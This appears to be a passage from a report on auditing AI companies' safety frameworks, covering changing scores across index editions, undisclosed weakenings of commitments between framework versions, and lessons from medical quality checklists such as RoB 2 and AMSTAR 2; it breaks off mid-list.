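All four companies in the table got better grades in July 2025 than in December 2024. Between the two editions, the Future of Life Institute "updated and improved" its indicators, cut the survey down to focus on risk management, and lost two reviewers and gained one. Its published method includes no regrading of the old evidence under the new arrangements, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from improvements at the companies and how much from changes to the index.

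From then on, the Future of Life Institute tried to keep the indicators stable. In December 2025, it claimed that this allowed comparison across editions as well as across companies. In July 2026, it claimed that the largely stable indicators make "both genuine progress and persistent gaps visible", and it printed each company's previous grade in the scorecard.

The indicators did change less than before. The Institute began with 33 in July 2025. In December it dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, because nobody could repeat them on newer models, and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. It also added three indicators about voluntary commitments, for a total of 35. In July 2026 it kept all 35 and added two, on safety incidents and military use. So 31 of the present 37 indicators date from July 2025. (The December report puts the number it kept at 32 out of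 34, which doesn't fit the 33 in the earlier report or the new total.)

Even a small change to the criteria can change a company's grade. The three criteria added in December 2025 were whether a company had signed the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and the Institute's own statement against developing superintelligence for now. A company that had signed none of them could lose marks without changing what it did. In that edition, Meta's grade for information sharing fell from D to D-, and the Institute recommended, among other things, that Meta sign the EU code.

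The Institute also moved an indicator without including the move in its list of changes. In July 2025, lobbying on AI safety laws was one of five governance indicators. By December, a similar indicator on policy engagement was one of ten under information sharing. If a reviewer weights indicators equally, the indicator's share of the overall score fell from 3.3% (1/5 × 1/6) to 1.7% (1/10 × 1/6).

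Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B- in the same edition, although the Institute praised it for improving its governance by sharing more about its whistleblowing policy. Moving the indicator could be part of the reason, since the Institute considered Anthropic relatively supportive of AI legislation. The addition of two new reviewers could also have contributed. Or the panel may have found real faults that outweighed the improvement.

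Anthropic's overall score has hardly moved in three editions (2.64, 2.67 and 2.66), but its grades in individual domains have changed. Between July 2025 and July 2026, its grade rose from C to B- for safety frameworks and from D to D+ for existential safety, and fell from A- to B for governance and from A- to B+ for information sharing. Because these changes cancel out, the steady overall score doesn't show that Anthropic's practices stayed the same. Anthropic also answered the survey in 2026, which it hadn't done in July 2025, so reviewers had more evidence.

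The rise in the safety frameworks grade is the strangest, because the panel accused companies of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One reviewer blamed Anthropic for undermining frameworks across the industry by replacing its promise to pause unilaterally. The four indicators for this domain had the same names in all three editions. Perhaps the reviewers thought that Anthropic's added detail on thresholds and outside review made up for the weaker promise, or perhaps the newer reviewers were more generous. The domain grade doesn't show which explanation is right, but a separate mark for the pause commitment would at least have shown that it had been weakened.

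DeepSeek's scores swing even more, from 0.37 in July 2025 to 1.02 in December 2025 and 0.47 in July 2026. It had no safety framework at any point. In December, the Institute began briefing reviewers on Chinese regulation to correct a Western bias it had acknowledged in July, and the reviewers commended several practices that Chinese law requires. That probably explains much of the rise. But reviewers still received the briefing in July 2026, when DeepSeek's grade for information sharing fell from C- to D- on the same ten indicators. DeepSeek may have become less open, but a company's conduct is unlikely to nearly triple in quality within five months and then lose most of that gain in the next seven.

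Changes to the panel alone could produce such differences. Four reviewers have served on all four panels. Between December 2025 and July 2026, two of the eight reviewers left and one joined. If the two who left had graded everyone a full letter lower than their colleagues did, and the newcomer graded like the rest, every score would have risen by 0.25 with no change in the evidence. Only xAI's and DeepSeek's scores changed by more than that.

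Converting scores to letter grades also adds some noise. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which is far too little to call a decline. The July 2026 scorecard shows this as a drop from C+ to C, while the text of the same report still gives OpenAI a C+. The Institute rounds down everywhere else, so a C is consistent with its other grades.

The Institute could fix much of this with little extra work. It has every reviewer's grades, so it could publish a second series of scores based only on the four reviewers who have been on the panel throughout, without disclosing their individual grades. It can't compute a score for just the 31 shared indicators, because reviewers grade whole domains. But it could ask a few reviewers to grade the December 2025 evidence again alongside the next edition's.

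### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't grade frameworks, but its three editions illustrate the same problems with rounder numbers.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 100, substantially revised | 40 |

The indicators stayed the same in 2024, but the researchers changed how they gathered evidence, which may explain part of the 21-point rise. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and then published them. On average, each company's report disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators.

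The rise reflects real disclosures that the public can now read, but most of it came from companies answering a direct request. An auditor of safety frameworks could produce a similar rise by inviting companies to clarify their texts before scoring, and should expect the gain to shrink if the invitations stop.

In 2025 Wan and colleagues revised the indicators, adding some on topics such as data acquisition and how people use the models, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The average score fell by 18 points. They interpreted this as a loss of transparency, and some companies may well have become more secretive, but tougher indicators and less open newcomers would also lower the average. Scoring the companies' 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would show how much of the fall comes from the indicators, and averaging only the companies in both editions would remove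 the effect of the newcomers.

### SaferAI's changing figures

Stelling and colleagues promise to keep SaferAI's method fixed so that readers can track each company over time. The promise can only cover ratings from 2025 onwards, because the October 2024 ratings used a different scale, criteria and evidence. Multiplying the old scores out of 5 by 20 gives percentages, but these still aren't comparable with the 2025 scores. A company that scored 2 out of 5 in 2024 and 40% in 2025 could have improved a great deal or become worse.

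SaferAI could extend the series backwards by scoring the frameworks that existed in October 2024 against the present 65 criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one, so this would take 195 judgements. Meta didn't publish its framework until February 2025, so under the present rules it had nothing to score in 2024 and its series has to start a year later.

Scores can also change without a new edition. The earlier version of SaferAI's paper gives Anthropic 35%, and the later version gives it 34%. The later figure is consistent with Anthropic's four dimension scores in that version (26%, 21%, 41% and 49%), which average 34.25%, so at least one mark probably changed between the versions. The change could have been small, since moving a criterion worth 3% of the total by one 25-point step shifts the total by 0.75 points.

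The peer ceiling is 52% in the earlier version, 54% in the later version's abstract and 51% in its results section. The last two differ because the later version's summary gives a ceiling of 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, while its results section gives 28%. The ceilings for the other three dimensions are 47%, 54% and 75% in both places, so the four average 53.75% with the summary's figure and 51% with the results section's.

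The 39% figure is probably right. OpenAI scores 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, so the ceiling could only be that low if hardly any company beat OpenAI on any criterion in the dimension. That seems unlikely because Meta is just one point behind. The results section may have kept an old figure, or someone may have entered the best company's score by mistake.

The difference affects the paper's argument that good methods for risk analysis don't exist yet. With a ceiling of 28%, a company at the median could gain only 11 points in risk analysis by copying its peers. With a ceiling of 39%, it could gain 22. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling in both cases, but the 28% figure makes the argument look much stronger than it is.

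A reader who took 52% from the first version and 54% from the second might also think the industry had improved, even though both figures describe frameworks from 2025. Auditors can prevent this by generating every table and summary from one spreadsheet and attaching a dated list of corrections. Anyone who cites SaferAI should also name the version, especially since SaferAI updated its online ratings again in July 2026.

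### When to raise the standard

A checklist that never changes eventually stops being useful. If every company gets full marks on a criterion, that criterion no longer distinguishes between them or gives them a reason to do more. Auditors may also learn that a practice they rewarded doesn't work. And because models change, safeguards against hacking that were adequate in 2024 may be far too weak for a system like Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute.

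This last reason is awkward because a framework can become less adequate even if its text stays the same. The company would reasonably object if the auditor presented the lower score as a decline in its commitments. The auditor can avoid this objection by publishing two scores, one against the original standard and one against the current standard. Readers can use the first to see whether the company's commitments have become stronger or weaker, and the second to see whether they are enough for the models it now builds.

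Raising the standard every year would make scores hard to compare across editions and penalize companies that had just met the previous edition's criteria. Revising the criteria every two or three years seems reasonable, with an earlier revision only if a criterion turns out to be harmful or AI capabilities jump. The auditor should publish the new criteria before the cut-off date, give reasons for each change, and say which criteria have become more demanding and which have only been clarified. In the first edition that uses the new criteria, the auditor should score every framework against both the old and new versions.

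The auditor should be slow to remove a criterion that every company meets, because it can still detect a company weakening its commitments later. If an auditor had deleted the criterion for a pause commitment once the leading companies all had one, there would have been no mark to lower when they weakened theirs. The auditor can instead give such a criterion a small weight, or make it a critical criterion that earns no marks of its own.

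## Tracing what changed between versions of a framework

SaferAI gave Google DeepMind's framework 20% in July 2025. Google DeepMind replaced the framework with version 3.0 that September, and SaferAI's later ratings also give the new version 20%. Yet Stelling and colleagues list five ways in which version 3.0 is weaker or vaguer than version 2.0. The July ratings used the same scale and number of criteria as the later ones, as Semafor's reporting at the time shows, so a new scale can't explain why the total stayed the same.

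Much of this is due to the weights. The five changes lowered marks on four criteria, whose effective weights add up to about 7.4%. A one-step drop in each mark on SaferAI's scale would lower the total by only about 1.5 points. Version 3.0 also strengthened seven commitments and added eight, by Zhu's count, and these could have offset that loss.

A total can also fail to reflect a weakening because the weaker wording still fits the same anchor, or because the checklist has no criterion for what the company dropped. To see how a company's promises changed, an auditor has to compare the two versions promise by promise, as Zhu did for twelve revisions.

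### Matching the commitments

Tracing changes starts with a list of every commitment in the earlier version. Zhu counts a sentence as a commitment if its subject is the developer, or a named role at the developer, and it promises an action, whether the verb is "must" or "may". A statement of practice, such as "we test models before release", counts as a firm promise because policies often state standing rules in the present tense. Definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests don't count. By this method, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework contains 33 commitments.

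The auditor next looks for each commitment's counterpart in the later version, even if the company has reworded it or moved it to another section, and then codes each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. "Relocated" means the commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. "Added" means it has no counterpart in the earlier version.

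An auditor who skips a framework's companion documents will record too many removals. When Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0, it left out a commitment to plan audits of its security programme. Zhu first accepted the code "removed" but changed it to "relocated" because Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework contains a looser equivalent.

Many edits leave a promise as binding as before. A change is material only if it alters at least one of six things. All the examples below are real except the one on disclosure.

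| Dimension | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Meta's framework covers models that match or exceed the frontier | It covers only models that exceed the frontier |
| Threshold or trigger | xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of honesty | xAI applies general "risk acceptance criteria" |
| Actor | xAI has outside red teams test its safeguards | xAI no longer promises outside testing |
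| Strength of obligation | Google DeepMind's safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| What the company discloses | A company publishes full test results | It publishes a summary |
| Consequence | Meta's rule for a high-risk model is "Do not release" | The rule is "Deploy with mitigations" |

The codebook ranks strength of obligation on four levels. "Must", "will" and plain statements of practice are at the top, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Changing "will" to "aim to" is material, but changing "must" to "will" is not.

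Auditors need a separate rule for items deleted from lists. If a company promises to test for risks "including cyberattacks" and later deletes cyberattacks, the change is material because the company had committed to testing for them. If the promise said "for example, cyberattacks", the deletion is material only if it changes the commitment itself.

Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research shows how hard it can be to judge whether a wording change counts. Version 2.0 required progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and version 3.0 required progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The "e.g. 2x" is an illustration, so deleting it might not count by itself. But the company also replaced a named period with an unspecified one, which makes it harder to prove that a model has crossed the threshold. Version 2.0 also covered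 a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while version 3.0 covers one that "has been used". An auditor who only looked for deleted numbers would miss that the threshold no longer mentions models that could speed up research but haven't yet done so.

### Checking the developer's own account

For each material change, Zhu then asks whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn about the change. The account can be a changelog, a version history, an announcement post or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit), but not an employee's personal comments.

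Meta announced in its changelog that the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve. This change is only partly announced, because the changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" without showing that the interval got longer. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The second has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and this change is silent because none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions it.

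The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / material changes

lenient rate = silent / material changes

Google DeepMind's revision from 2.0 to 3.0 made 32 material changes, of which 13 were silent, 11 partly announced and 8 announced:

strict rate = (13 + 11) / 32 = 0.75

lenient rate = 13 / 32 = 0.41

The gap of 0.34 is the share of changes that the company partly announced. The eight changes it fully announced were three strengthened commitments and five new ones. It did not fully announce any of the 17 commitments it had weakened, removed or relocated. In its announcement post, the company described the capability thresholds as "sharpened", although the threshold for AI research no longer included a number.

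### What twelve revisions show

Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks from all twelve developers that have published one. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu's main analysis covers twelve pairs and 710 coded rows, each with the wording from both versions. It leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, because a redline shows every change by definition.

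Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. These eight revisions made 392 material changes, of which the accounts left out 252 on the strict reading (64%, 95% interval 59% to 69%) and 118 on the lenient reading (30%). The last column of the table below gives the share of material changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated the commitment.

| Revision | Account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakening share |
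|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List | 21 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 69% |
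| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 73% |

The other four revisions were xAI's. They contained 88 material changes, and xAI gave no account of them. Without an account, these revisions have no silent revision rate, so xAI avoids a bad figure by not explaining its changes. Counting all 88 changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, which is 75%. (For Google DeepMind's version 3.0, the paper's tables disagree by one about the number of such changes, too little to affect the result.)

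Weakenings were also harder to spot in the companies' accounts of what changed. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings counted as unmentioned, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mention the two kinds of change about equally often, but describe weakenings more vaguely.

Even the strict difference is less certain than its p-value of 0.022 suggests, because Zhu's test treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share one account of what changed. Zhu considers the same test too generous when comparing lists with prose. If each revision is counted once instead, weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of eight revisions. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time if weakenings and strengthenings were equally likely to be silent.

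Structural secrecy, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, may explain incomplete accounts. Specialists in a large organisation see only their own part of the work, so the people who write a changelog may record the changes they intended and miss others. That would explain gaps in general, but not why there would be more gaps among weakenings. Zhu therefore thinks the pattern fits a different theory, that organisations advertise the rules they add and stay quiet about those they relax. Zhu doesn't infer intent, and the data can't settle the matter because the lenient rates barely differ.

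Longer accounts don't seem to help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words, yet 67% of the changes are silent on the strict reading. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates of silent changes, with a rank correlation of −0.58. But with only eight revisions, a correlation that strong could easily be chance, and it shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes. The rate was slightly lower for lists (61%) than for prose (70%), but that difference could also be chance.

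### How the counting rules affect the results

The strict rate falls from 0.64 to 0.49 if the auditor counts sections of a framework instead of commitments. If a company announces only one of four material changes in a section, Zhu's section count classifies the whole section as announced, even though three commitments changed silently. The lenient rate across the 170 sections is 0.20. If a section instead counts as silent when more than half its changes are silent, the strict rate is 0.58.

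It is reasonable to count either commitments or sections. A testing organisation that relies on one promise of access needs the rate for commitments, because it wants to know how likely it is that the promise changed without notice. Someone deciding which parts of a new version to reread can use the rate for sections. An auditor should choose between the two before seeing the results, because splitting one promise into three raises the rate whenever the company describes the change only in general terms.

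When a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu codes it as weakened and flags it. Leaving out the 54 flagged cases lowers the weakened share from 75% to 70%. If all 54 were counted as strengthened instead, the share would still be about 58%.

Including new commitments changes the result more. The 75% figure leaves out 173 additions, 57 of them in Meta's second framework. With those included, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes. Companies usually loosened a promise when they changed it, but that doesn't prove that the frameworks became weaker overall. The count also gives every commitment equal weight, so dropping a promise to pause development counts the same as dropping a routine review.

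The lenient rate depends heavily on judgement. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, mostly because Zhu moved 80 changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate counts both codes as silent, so it fell only from 67% to 64%. That makes it the better headline figure, although it depends on the distinction between partly and fully announced changes, where the model coders agreed least.

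The study has no comparison group either. Nobody knows whether banks or airlines explain changes to their published policies any better.

### From changed wording to lower marks

Stelling and colleagues identify specific edits that lowered the marks SaferAI gave xAI and Google DeepMind, and the criteria on which the marks fell. They could do this because both companies revised their frameworks during the assessment.

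| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | Lower marks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "may notify" law enforcement | Escalation procedures, sharing information with outside bodies |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring whether safeguards still work |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | A committee that advises management on risk |

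Tracing a lower mark to a change in wording is more useful to a reader than reporting a change in the total, because anyone can look up the two sentences and decide whether the lower mark is fair. Stelling and colleagues don't give the marks from before the revision, though, so a reader can't tell whether "may notify" lowered xAI's mark by one step of the scale or two.

Removing a commitment can matter more than its effect on the marks. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed in the August version. In July, it had released Grok 4. According to AI Lab Watch, which Stelling and colleagues cite, the model's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider that its security had to withstand, one week before releasing a model that required that level of security. An auditor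 should record the dates of nearby model releases beside each change so that readers can consider whether the company rewrote a rule to avoid breaking it, though the dates alone don't prove that it did.

Tracing changes can also catch the auditor's own mistakes. Stelling and colleagues still praise Google DeepMind for its three councils in their company summaries, although they note in their list of changes that version 3.0 no longer names them. The mark is low, at 10%, so the praise is probably left over from the earlier version.

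### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, is the most heavily revised framework in the corpus. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would pause training if a model's capabilities required stronger security than the company had in place. Under version 3.0, a delay depends on Anthropic's position in the industry. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic believes it has lost its significant lead.

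Anthropic explained this openly in the announcement post. It argued that the revised policy has "more realistic unilateral commitments" that are difficult but achievable, and still maps the risks that the industry must address together. Stelling and colleagues contrast this explanation with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

They also cite the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk, perhaps because a company that must stop when a model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. If the careful company then falls behind, its less careful competitors will be building the most capable models.

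These are serious arguments for changing the policy, but the new commitment is still weaker than the old one. Version 3.0 no longer requires Anthropic to stop alone when competitors are close behind, which is when commercial pressure is greatest. If companies all make their restraint depend on one another's behaviour, they could also lower their standards together. An auditor should therefore lower the mark for the pause policy and give Anthropic credit for its explanation under the transparency criterion.

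Anthropic's explanation was also incomplete. Of the 86 material changes, Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partly announced and 27 as silent. For example, Anthropic did not mention in its account that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu was generous in classing some of the 28 as announced. Version 2.2 included a commitment to delete model weights in certain circumstances. Zhu counts its removal as announced because the post described more realistic commitments in general terms, but few readers would have guessed from this that the deletion promise was gone.

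Anthropic was less open about an earlier change of the same kind. Version 1.0 committed the company to pausing if its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to make them safe. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" when required safeguards weren't ready. Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account.

### A duty to list every change

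Zhu proposes legally requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment, and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. California already requires companies to justify material modifications, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. But a company can meet either requirement with a general explanation, as Anthropic's account of version 3.0 illustrates. Readers can use such an explanation to judge whether the reasons are good, but they need a list to check whether the company has left anything out.

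The laws don't seem to have made accounts more complete so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's act took effect on January 1, 2026, and 67% for the five after it. The two groups contain different companies and are too small to show whether the act had any effect.

Zhu argues that a redline would satisfy the duty mechanically. To test how much a redline adds, Zhu traced Anthropic's small revision from 3.0 to 3.1, which made five material changes across 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, while the changelog and version history alone left two undisclosed on the strict reading.

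However, Anthropic didn't state the direction of those two changes in any of its documents, so a redline alone wouldn't meet the duty as Zhu defines it. A redline also marks trivial edits the same way as important ones. Six of the 15 marked passages in version 3.1 were editorial. In a complete rewrite like version 3.0, a redline would mark so much of the text that readers could easily miss the important changes. Regulators should therefore require a redline, because it is hard to falsify, and also a list of changes, which is easy to read.

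The companies would still decide which changes to list. California's act doesn't define "material modification", and a company could classify an awkward change as a clarification. The codebook's six dimensions would be a reasonable starting point for a definition. With a redline beside the list, outsiders could also find changes the company left out. The EU's AI Office could start checking now, because signatories of the code must already send the office every update.

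### Keeping the record current

Version numbers don't reliably identify a text. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file without changing its version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but the replacement for Meta's version 1.1 in March 2025 made two material changes. It narrowed the framework's scope to models that exceed the frontier, and it altered the trigger for withholding a model. Auditors should therefore keep a copy of each file and record its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. Companies can also withdraw old versions. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so only people who saved copies can check the changelog.

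The corpus ends in July 2026, and its latest frameworks are Anthropic's version 3.4 and Naver's version 2.0. Before relying on it, readers should check the companies' policy pages and the Internet Archive for newer versions, and treat the scores of any revised framework as out of date.

A small audit team can avoid tracing every commitment if it keeps a quotation for each mark, as SaferAI does. It can then search each new version for the quoted sentences and rescore the criteria whose evidence has changed. For example, SaferAI gave Microsoft 90% for describing its governance, partly because the company committed to six-monthly reviews. If those reviews are the discussions that Microsoft now promises only every twelve months, a search for the quoted sentence would show that the mark needs rechecking. This method won't detect new commitments, so someone still has to read the new version in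 full.

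## What checklist reviews of medical studies and environmental reports show

Checklist audits of safety frameworks are only a few years old, but reviewers in medicine and environmental planning have graded documents against checklists for more than thirty years. Medical researchers grade the reports of clinical trials to decide how far to trust the results. Planning authorities grade environmental impact statements, which predict the damage that a proposed road, mine or factory would do. Both groups have tested their checklists, and some of the results are discouraging.

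### Twenty-five scales for the same trials

A systematic review considers the results of a treatment's trials together. A badly run trial can make the treatment look better than it is, so reviewers need to know which trials are good. Many used to rely on quality scales, which award points for features of a trial and add them up. In *Assessing the Quality of Reports of Randomized Clinical Trials*, Jadad and colleagues (1996) wrote that scales have the theoretical advantage of giving a numerical estimate of quality that others could easily replicate. Percentage scores for AI safety frameworks are appealing for the same reason.

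In 1999, Jüni and colleagues tested how much the choice of scale matters. They took 17 trials that compared two forms of the blood thinner heparin, low-molecular-weight and standard, for preventing blood clots after surgery. They sorted the trials into high and low quality with each of 25 scales, and calculated how well the low-molecular-weight form worked in each group.

| Number of scales | Trials the scale rated high quality | Trials the scale rated low quality |
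|---|---|---|
| 6 | No significant advantage for low-molecular-weight heparin | Better protection with it |
| 7 | Better protection with it | No significant advantage |
| 12 | Similar to the low-quality trials | Similar to the high-quality trials |

A doctor who trusted only the high-quality trials could therefore have reached different conclusions about whether the low-molecular-weight form was better, depending on the scale used to rate the trials. The trials rated high-quality on one scale showed a 37% lower risk of a clot, while those rated high-quality on another showed a 10% reduction, which could easily have been chance.

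The total scores also had no significant association with the size of the treatment effect, but one feature of the trials did. When outcome assessors knew which treatment a patient had received, low-molecular-weight heparin looked 35% more effective on average. That result is shaky, since the 95% interval runs from 1% to 57% and Jüni and colleagues tested three such features. A larger study, *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002), looked for similar associations across many areas of medicine. According to *Quality of studies included*, it covered 276 trials and found no association between the treatment effect and either double blinding or hiding the next patient's treatment from the staff who enrol patients. So the evidence against total scores is stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

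Assendelft, Koes and colleagues had revised their 1991 checklist, and they objected in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* (2000) that Jüni and colleagues' comparison used the old version. Newer scales may well agree with each other better than the old ones did. But researchers had already published reviews using the old scales, and readers of those reviews had no way of knowing that another scale might have reversed the conclusion.

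Auditors could run the same experiment on safety frameworks. They could score the twelve published frameworks with SaferAI's criteria, with the rubric of Alaga and colleagues, and with a list drawn from the EU's code of practice, then check whether the same companies rank in the top half each time. The same raters would score the same texts with each checklist, unlike in a comparison of SaferAI's ratings with the AI Safety Index, so any disagreement would come from the checklists.

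Such an experiment couldn't show which checklist is right, though. Jüni and colleagues could compare quality scores with the trials' results, and an unexpectedly large benefit in the weaker trials is a sign of bias. Framework auditors don't yet have an outcome to compare scores with. Catastrophes are too rare, and even a more common outcome, such as broken commitments, would give them data from only about a dozen companies. With twelve companies, a correlation between scores and outcomes must reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

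### Why Cochrane stopped adding up points

Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of healthcare, came to distrust total scores partly because of the items they included. *Quality of studies included* cites the 2005 edition of Cochrane's handbook for the objection that many scales include items with no direct bearing on whether a trial's result is valid. For example, a scale might give a point for calculating in advance how many patients the trial needed. This calculation affects how precise the result is, but a precise result can still be wrong. This problem and the heparin study were together a good reason to judge each source of bias separately.

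Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, *RoB 2*, covers five domains, including how the trial assigned patients to treatments and how it handled missing data. In each domain, the rater answers a few factual "signalling questions", which lead to a judgement of low risk of bias, some concerns, or high risk. The domain judgements lead to an overall judgement without a points total, so a well-run randomisation can't compensate for missing data.

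Like the old medical scales, SaferAI's total combines criteria that serve different purposes. Some concern whether a company would keep a risk under control, and others concern how much the company tells outsiders. A reader who only wants to know about the safeguards can't judge them from the total. SaferAI also publishes a score for every criterion and dimension, and an auditor who follows Cochrane's example would lead with those.

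RoB 2 also requires reviewers to judge each outcome of a trial separately. A trial may measure deaths reliably and pain badly, so a single judgement for the whole trial would mislead. Minozzi and colleagues (2022) found that many reviews ignored this guidance and judged whole trials. Framework auditors do much the same when they give a single mark to a company's plans for every kind of risk.

The comparison is limited because RoB 2's domains are ways a trial can get a wrong answer, while SaferAI's dimensions are stages of risk management. Researchers can study how much each source of error affects a trial's result, but nobody has measured how much improving governance, for instance, lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Rating the dimensions separately keeps a strong one from hiding a weak one, but it doesn't show which weakness is the most dangerous.

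### How well trained raters agree on RoB 2

One purpose of signalling questions is to make raters more consistent, according to *Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane's revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Crocker, Lam and colleagues, 2023). In an early test, reported in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four raters independently judged the main outcome of 70 trials. Their agreement on the overall judgement was poor. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.16 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.24).

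Agreement was highest on the randomisation process, at 0.45, and lowest on one version of the domain that covers departures from the planned treatment, at 0.04. The raters struggled with the new terminology and the wording of the questions, and didn't always know enough about the medical subject. Inexperience doesn't explain the low agreement, because they had substantial experience of systematic reviews.

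The overall judgement was also less reliable than the judgements on most individual domains. This can easily happen when one bad domain is enough to lower the overall rating, because a disagreement about any domain can change the result. If two raters agree on each of five domains 80% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they agree on all five only about 33% of the time. A framework audit has the same problem if failing a critical criterion caps the overall rating, so an auditor who reports good agreement on individual criteria should also report how often raters reached the same overall rating after applying the cap.

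Two years later, *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether detailed instructions would help. Four raters used RoB 2 on 16 trials of cannabis and cannabinoids for people with multiple sclerosis. They first rated five trials as a calibration exercise, and agreed less than they would have by chance. They then wrote instructions for answering each signalling question for this disease and treatment.

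| Stage | Trials | Kappa for the overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Before the instructions | Five calibration trials | −0.15 |
| With the instructions | First five trials | 0.11 |
| With the instructions | Other 11 trials | 0.42 |

The average time per trial also fell, from 168.5 minutes to 41. The calibration exercise and the document together took about 40 hours.

The instructions probably helped, but how much is uncertain, because the raters had also had a lot of practice by the time they reached the last 11 trials, and those trials may have been easier to judge. A kappa based on five trials is also imprecise. An experiment with Cochrane's older tool provides stronger evidence. It compared minimal training with intensive, standardised training for inexperienced raters. Pairs with minimal training reached kappas of 0 to 0.38 across items, while pairs with intensive training reached 0.93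 to 1. The intensively trained raters also came closer to a set of reference judgements, so the training improved more than their agreement with each other.

Spending 40 hours on calibration seems worthwhile for a framework audit. If each of SaferAI's 780 judgements took ten minutes, the scoring alone would take 130 hours, and the auditor could reuse the instructions in the next edition. The instructions should be as specific as those for the cannabis trials, because a general scale from "partially addressed" to "exemplary" resembles the signalling questions on their own, which experienced raters interpreted differently.

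Framework auditors have the advantage of rating only about a dozen documents, few enough for the instructions to cover most of the wording. But trial reports follow conventions that frameworks lack. A rater usually knows where to look in a trial report for the method of randomisation, whereas a framework's commitment to pause might appear under governance, under mitigation or in an appendix. The medical kappas therefore can't be used to predict how well framework raters would agree, but they are a reason not to assume that experienced people will agree without calibration.

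### AMSTAR 2 and its critical domains

Systematic reviews can be badly done too, and doctors often rely on them instead of reading the trials. *AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) is a 16-item checklist for grading these reviews. Raters check, for example, whether two people selected the studies independently and whether the review's authors declared their conflicts of interest. They answer each item "yes" or "no", and some items also allow "partial yes".

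Seven of the items are critical. They cover whether the authors:

- registered a protocol before they began
- searched the literature adequately
- justified leaving studies out
- assessed the risk of bias in the studies they included
- combined the results with suitable methods
- took the risk of bias into account when interpreting the results
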